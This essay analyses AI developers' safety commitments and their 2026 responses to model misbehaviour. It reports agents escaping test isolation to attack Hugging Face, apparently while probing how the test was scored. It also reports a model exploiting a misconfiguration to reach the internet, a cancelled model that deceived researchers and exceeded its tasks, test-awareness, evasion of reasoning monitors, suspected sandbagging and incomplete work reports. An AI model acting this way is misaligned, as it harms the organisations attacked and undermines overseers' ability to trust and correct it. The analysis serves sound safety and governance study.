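Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because securing one company's model does little good if people can steal a similar one elsewhere. It added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar but, unlike OpenAI, it listed no conditions to meet first. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

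All three companies have kept the option to do less on safety if their competitors do less. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguards. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same promise, because it could turn competition into a reason to be careful.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to develop their models more slowly. Employees in the industry issued their own call in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but they can't bind their employers.

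In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates his three proposals. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

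The step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow anything down by itself. Evaluators could tell the public that a company is moving too fast, which would help rivals trust each other, but the company could carry on regardless. Both steps that might limit its speed depend on governments or competitors.

In the sequel, Amodei proposes legislation including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He says Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but a company in Karnofsky's grey zone might never become sure enough to act on it.

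Amodei also argues that a company can lead its competitors to act more responsibly. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for a leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic then encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

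Amodei's critics can point out that his company was speeding up its AI development at the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

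A company can sincerely want rules that slow down every developer and still move fast until those rules exist. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same, so the essays are weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up. Amodei offered better evidence when he gave a critic, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, a list of choices that involved sacrifices. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the list included delaying a model called Mythos, clashing with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

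### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Appendix A soon became relevant in practice. In early November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably also met its measure of "dramatic acceleration".

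On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

This gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Under the old policy, a similar finding could have forced Anthropic to stop, so its staff would have had a strong reason to wait for better proof. Instead, the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast. But METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about its risks. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească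 singură*, a Romanian news report, gives 19 November as the date trading was due to start.

It is less clear whether Anthropic now has to delay anything. Its promise for when it is in the lead covers models that it will "imminently develop", so a forecast could meet the first half of the condition. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, and Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's unreleased models. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it has no clear lead and therefore doesn't have to wait.

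### Weak commitment or shared problem?

A company can care about safety and still make its promise conditional. If two companies would both rather wait, but neither wants to wait alone, each can sensibly promise to wait if the other does. An unconditional promise might make things worse, since a rival would know it could win by rushing ahead.

The amount of evidence a company demands is more revealing. In the earlier example of two level companies, one with an enmity of 0.4 should wait only if it is at least 70% sure that the other will. Now suppose a company has no enmity and believes that its rival's rushed system would carry a 40% risk, against 30% for its own. It should wait if there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will too, because the gain if both wait is much larger than the loss if it waits alone. A company that cared only about avoiding disaster would therefore wait on fairly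 weak evidence that its rivals would do the same, while Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all of them.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the example leaves out the influence a company loses over later, more dangerous systems if it falls behind. But a company that only wanted to win could say the same thing, and the argument would apply to every model in turn.

A company that blames a shared problem should also work hard to solve it. Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and Amodei now asks for limits on the industry's speed. But Mowshowitz says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Amodei opposes such a broad override in his November essay.

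Anthropic seems to be right that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping. But it has written its promises so that it can usually continue when it is uncertain about rivals. If the leading companies stay close in capability, its strongest promise to delay may never apply.

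## What did developers do in 2026 when their models misbehaved?

Months before Anthropic declared that threshold met, AI companies had to decide what to do about models that had already misbehaved. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, had doubted that catching a model misbehaving would make its developer stop. In a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research and whose monitoring catches one of them trying to escape.

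Shlegeris thought the company might well keep using the system. Staff who already worried about misalignment would take the attempt as proof, but others could call it a freak event or say that the model was imitating stories about rogue AI in its training data. If the company stopped using the system, it would also lose most of its research workforce while its competitors carried on.

### After an escape attempt

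A later post, Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, adds that a responsible developer could sometimes be justified in continuing to use a system it knew to be scheming, if the system could greatly reduce the danger from other developers' AI. This resembles the replacement argument, except that here the developer would be deploying a system it was sure was misaligned.

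How dangerous this would be depends on how much the company learns from each attempt it catches. Suppose a system's first attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the company learns nothing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. If the company learns enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, the total risk stays below 19% however often the system tries. Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about learning from caught attempts. It suspects that continuing to use a known schemer would carry only one to five times the risk the company had already run before catching the first attempt. It still calls continued use highly risky and fit only for desperate circumstances.

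The post also describes the minimum a reasonable company would do if it found that a model in normal use had made a serious attempt to escape or sabotage research. The company would tell the public and stop nearly all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It would resume use only if independent AI safety experts believed that doing so was the company's best way to reduce risk. Redwood Research doubts that companies would act this responsibly.

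One reply to Shlegeris is that the company may not get to decide alone. If people outside knew about the attempt, customers could leave and the government could step in, so even managers who found the evidence unconvincing might have to stop. This reply is strongest for attempts that do some harm. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot became a warning because the public used it, whereas an escape attempt that a company catches early may not frighten anyone outside the company. Good monitoring could therefore reduce public alarm, although it would be reckless to let attempts succeed to scare people.

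### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI faced such a decision in July 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded four days later that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR reviewed the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

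That motive makes the attack easier to explain away than an attempt to escape permanently. OpenAI stopped some of its work even though it could also have argued that Redwood Research's minimum policy didn't apply, since the policy covers normal use and the agents were in a test that asked them to hack things.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, right after the attack, the company paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

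OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the pause, partly to check its new safeguards before it attempted the large run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Under Redwood Research's policy, the company would have had to stop almost all use of comparable models, including by customers.

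The attack also revealed gaps in OpenAI's precautions. The company had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. After later tests, it said that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. Its internal models therefore had weaker safeguards than the ones it was selling, although they were at least as dangerous.

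OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitor raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring is better evidence of caution than the two-week pause because the expense is ongoing.

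The cost of the pause itself is hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size, but that figure excludes the delay to its research. OpenAI said its stricter security had come at "great cost" but gave no figure.

### Slowing Astra down and releasing it

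OpenAI also slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, it said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the slowdown would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Axios suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

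Three weeks later, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August and says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. METR and Redwood Research had published their findings about the Hugging Face attack two days before the restart, but OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided for itself when it had met them.

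On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

The threshold measures what a model can do, and OpenAI's framework allows it to release even a model confirmed to be dangerous if safeguards reduce the risk enough. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added a monitor that could stop unauthorised actions by the model. It also relied on Astra's good results in alignment tests, even though Astra often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

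The best reason for pausing training is probably that it gives people time to study the models that already exist. A pause may do less to delay new ones. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* points out that a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, already existed when Astra came out, and claims that OpenAI could train such a model largely within a week. If it can, the commentary argues, pauses in training won't mean very much. A company that trains so fast can easily make up two lost weeks, so a sceptic could say that the slowdown changed very little.

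### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which the company had spent much of the summer trying to prevent.

OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in July, although the model seems to have done much less damage this time. The Press Trust of India reported in September that the company had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This suggests that an incident can prompt a bigger response than the last one without doing more harm. The second escape showed that the repairs after the first had been incomplete, and OpenAI was under much closer public scrutiny by then.

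During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. Airlines and nuclear power stations rely on them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings surprises that make rigorous arguments difficult.

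Three days later, OpenAI resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also began using its most advanced models internally again on 1 October. OpenAI explained its reasons on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders couldn't judge the evidence until training had been under way for three weeks.

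OpenAI got its evidence mainly by having its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models, and cut its training environments off from the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the exercise OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in a lot of web software, and told its maintainers.

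This is good evidence that OpenAI's containment had improved, but not that it was secure. The company said its tests had revealed no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing. There could still have been a route that was harder to exploit, and a more capable model might manage to use it. The tests also relied on agents to look for flaws, and if some had held back, OpenAI would have seen fewer flaws than there were.

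On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

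The July attack turned out to be one of many. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these incidents may have been minor, but the company was still looking for them weeks after releasing Astra. In August, Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had told Axios that researchers were finding the problem more widespread and longer-running than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

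Even a perfect containment test would reveal little about the models' goals or whether they would behave well if released. OpenAI has a fair reason to test containment first, since it trains models before it has finished making them safe. However, it also intends to sell these models, and customers will give them access to the internet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI held back a finished model because of how it behaved. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its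 assigned tasks.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company refusing to release a model it could see was misaligned. The company knew about the problem before any customer did, and the model was better than the one it was selling.

But a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to open other applications and then give a misleading account of what it did. Carlsmith never expected developers to release such visibly unreliable systems on purpose.

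OpenAI also had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. That made abandoning an update much easier than it would be for a company whose only product was about to become obsolete.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as better at complicated professional work and notes that the release came days before Anthropic was due to go public. Customers had to wait between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

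OpenAI may not have solved the problem by then. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's own alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. For example, an agent might say that it had finished a program without mentioning that it couldn't get one part to run. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work, but then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse in one such respect than the model already on sale.

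The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model. OpenAI may also have decided that failing to mention an obstacle is much less serious than trying to deceive researchers, which seems reasonable. But outsiders can't tell how much better the replacement is, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks a similar score on a newer model is more worrying than it looks. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being tested for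 dangerous biological knowledge and, deliberately or not, did worse than it could have. That is a guess, since the model may have done badly because it lacked the ability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, cites the training pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how the company manages risk. These are fair examples, but they show OpenAI responding to misbehaviour it could see, and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that misbehaviour may be getting harder to see.

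### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos model at first, and Amodei counts that delay among the company's sacrifices for safety. By November, it had released later versions of the model.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The incidents went back to April. Meta reported similar escapes from its test environments. Axios also describes 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded during hacking tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Mythos 5.

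Anthropic and OpenAI reacted differently. On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause, and Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as something of a reversal of the companies' usual roles, and noted that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

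In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after that.

This schedule doesn't show that the new models were unsafe, because a company can shut down a risky training exercise and still safely sell a model it has already finished. But the pause apparently didn't keep any product from customers, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up if safety and sales conflicted.

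The tests were partly at fault, since a properly isolated model couldn't have reached a real organisation. Anthropic could therefore argue that it made sense to fix the tests and not stop everything else. But a badly configured test still gives some information about the model, because it matters whether a model stops or continues when it finds a way out of the test environment. The models may have believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, which would make their behaviour less sinister but just as dangerous to the organisations.

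### How well did the warnings work?

The failures of 2026 were good examples of warning shots, which are visible, limited failures that give evidence of a more serious danger. They had more effect than Shlegeris's essay might suggest. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped training the models it intended to release, though it could have dismissed the attack as the result of a badly designed test. It stopped again after a much less harmful incident. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, so at least one real company has been more cautious than the players who ran simulated ones.

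However, Redwood Research thinks a reasonable company that caught a schemer would let independent experts decide whether it could start again, and OpenAI didn't do this. The table shows what OpenAI relied on each time it resumed training or released a model, and what outsiders had checked.

| OpenAI's decision | Its main evidence | What outsiders had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Restart its largest training run, 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI reported no outside check of the restart |
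| Release GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tests of alignment and resistance to misuse; new monitoring | AISI and Apollo Research had tested the model |
| Resume training, 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to break out, followed by repairs | METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in a separate review but hadn't verified the repairs |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's; stronger safeguards | AISI and others had tested some of its abilities |

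In each case, OpenAI set the standard, judged whether it had met that standard, and stood to gain from concluding that it had. It may have judged correctly every time. But a developer that pauses in good faith can still misjudge its own test results when deciding whether to resume, and so deploy a misaligned system by mistake.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn, 25 days in all. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 30% and safety work halves it every year, 25 days would reduce it only to about 28.6%. A pause of that length can do much more good if the company already knows what to fix, as OpenAI did when it needed to isolate its computers better. It is probably too short for anyone to discover how to give a model better aims.

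So the length of OpenAI's pauses was mostly reasonable for the problem it was trying to solve, which was containment. But the pauses are limited evidence of a company's willingness to stop for misalignment. A company that was willing to wait 25 days might not wait if the only fix were years of research.

Outsiders knew about several of these failures or were likely to find out. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI realised who was responsible, and Anthropic probably could not have kept its models' break-ins at three organisations secret indefinitely. It is therefore hard to tell whether the companies acted out of concern for safety or fear of looking careless. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because the company found the model's faults in private, although it also had a commercial reason for the decision. OpenAI was slow to disclose the earlier escape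 of another unreleased model, which is less encouraging.

A company that responds mainly to embarrassment will respond less to problems that nobody outside can detect. When outsiders can detect a problem, the company's motives may not matter much if the result is the same.

The failures were also much less serious than the danger people fear most. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had judged these models capable of permanently taking power from people. The companies therefore had to weigh several weeks of delay against more hacking incidents, lawsuits and bad publicity, and the decision to stop was fairly easy. If a system might cause a catastrophe, a safety-conscious company would have a stronger reason to stop, but the system would probably also be worth far more to the company.

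Hidden misalignment is a more serious limit on warning shots. Suppose a company builds 20 models, four of them misaligned, and three of the four visibly misbehave in tests. It shelves those three and releases the other 17. The chance that a released model is misaligned falls from 20% to about 6%, so responding to the warnings helped a lot. But the remaining misaligned model is the one whose misalignment was best hidden, and the company may trust it more because the tests caught the other three. If the tests had caught none of the four, the company would have had no reason to pause and would have released all 20.

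For this reason, the events of 2026 are much better evidence about whether developers would knowingly deploy a misaligned model than about whether they would deploy one by mistake. A company noticed that a model was deceptive and chose not to sell it, as people who trust developers would have predicted. Nothing in 2026 shows what a company would do about a misaligned model that passed its tests, because the company would not know it had a decision to make.

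Pausing may also become more disruptive. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning it could substantially help with AI research. In Shlegeris's essay, the company is reluctant to stop because its AI systems do most of its research. OpenAI hadn't reached that point in 2026, but it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI builds one and then catches it trying to escape, pausing it for two weeks would stop most of the company's research.
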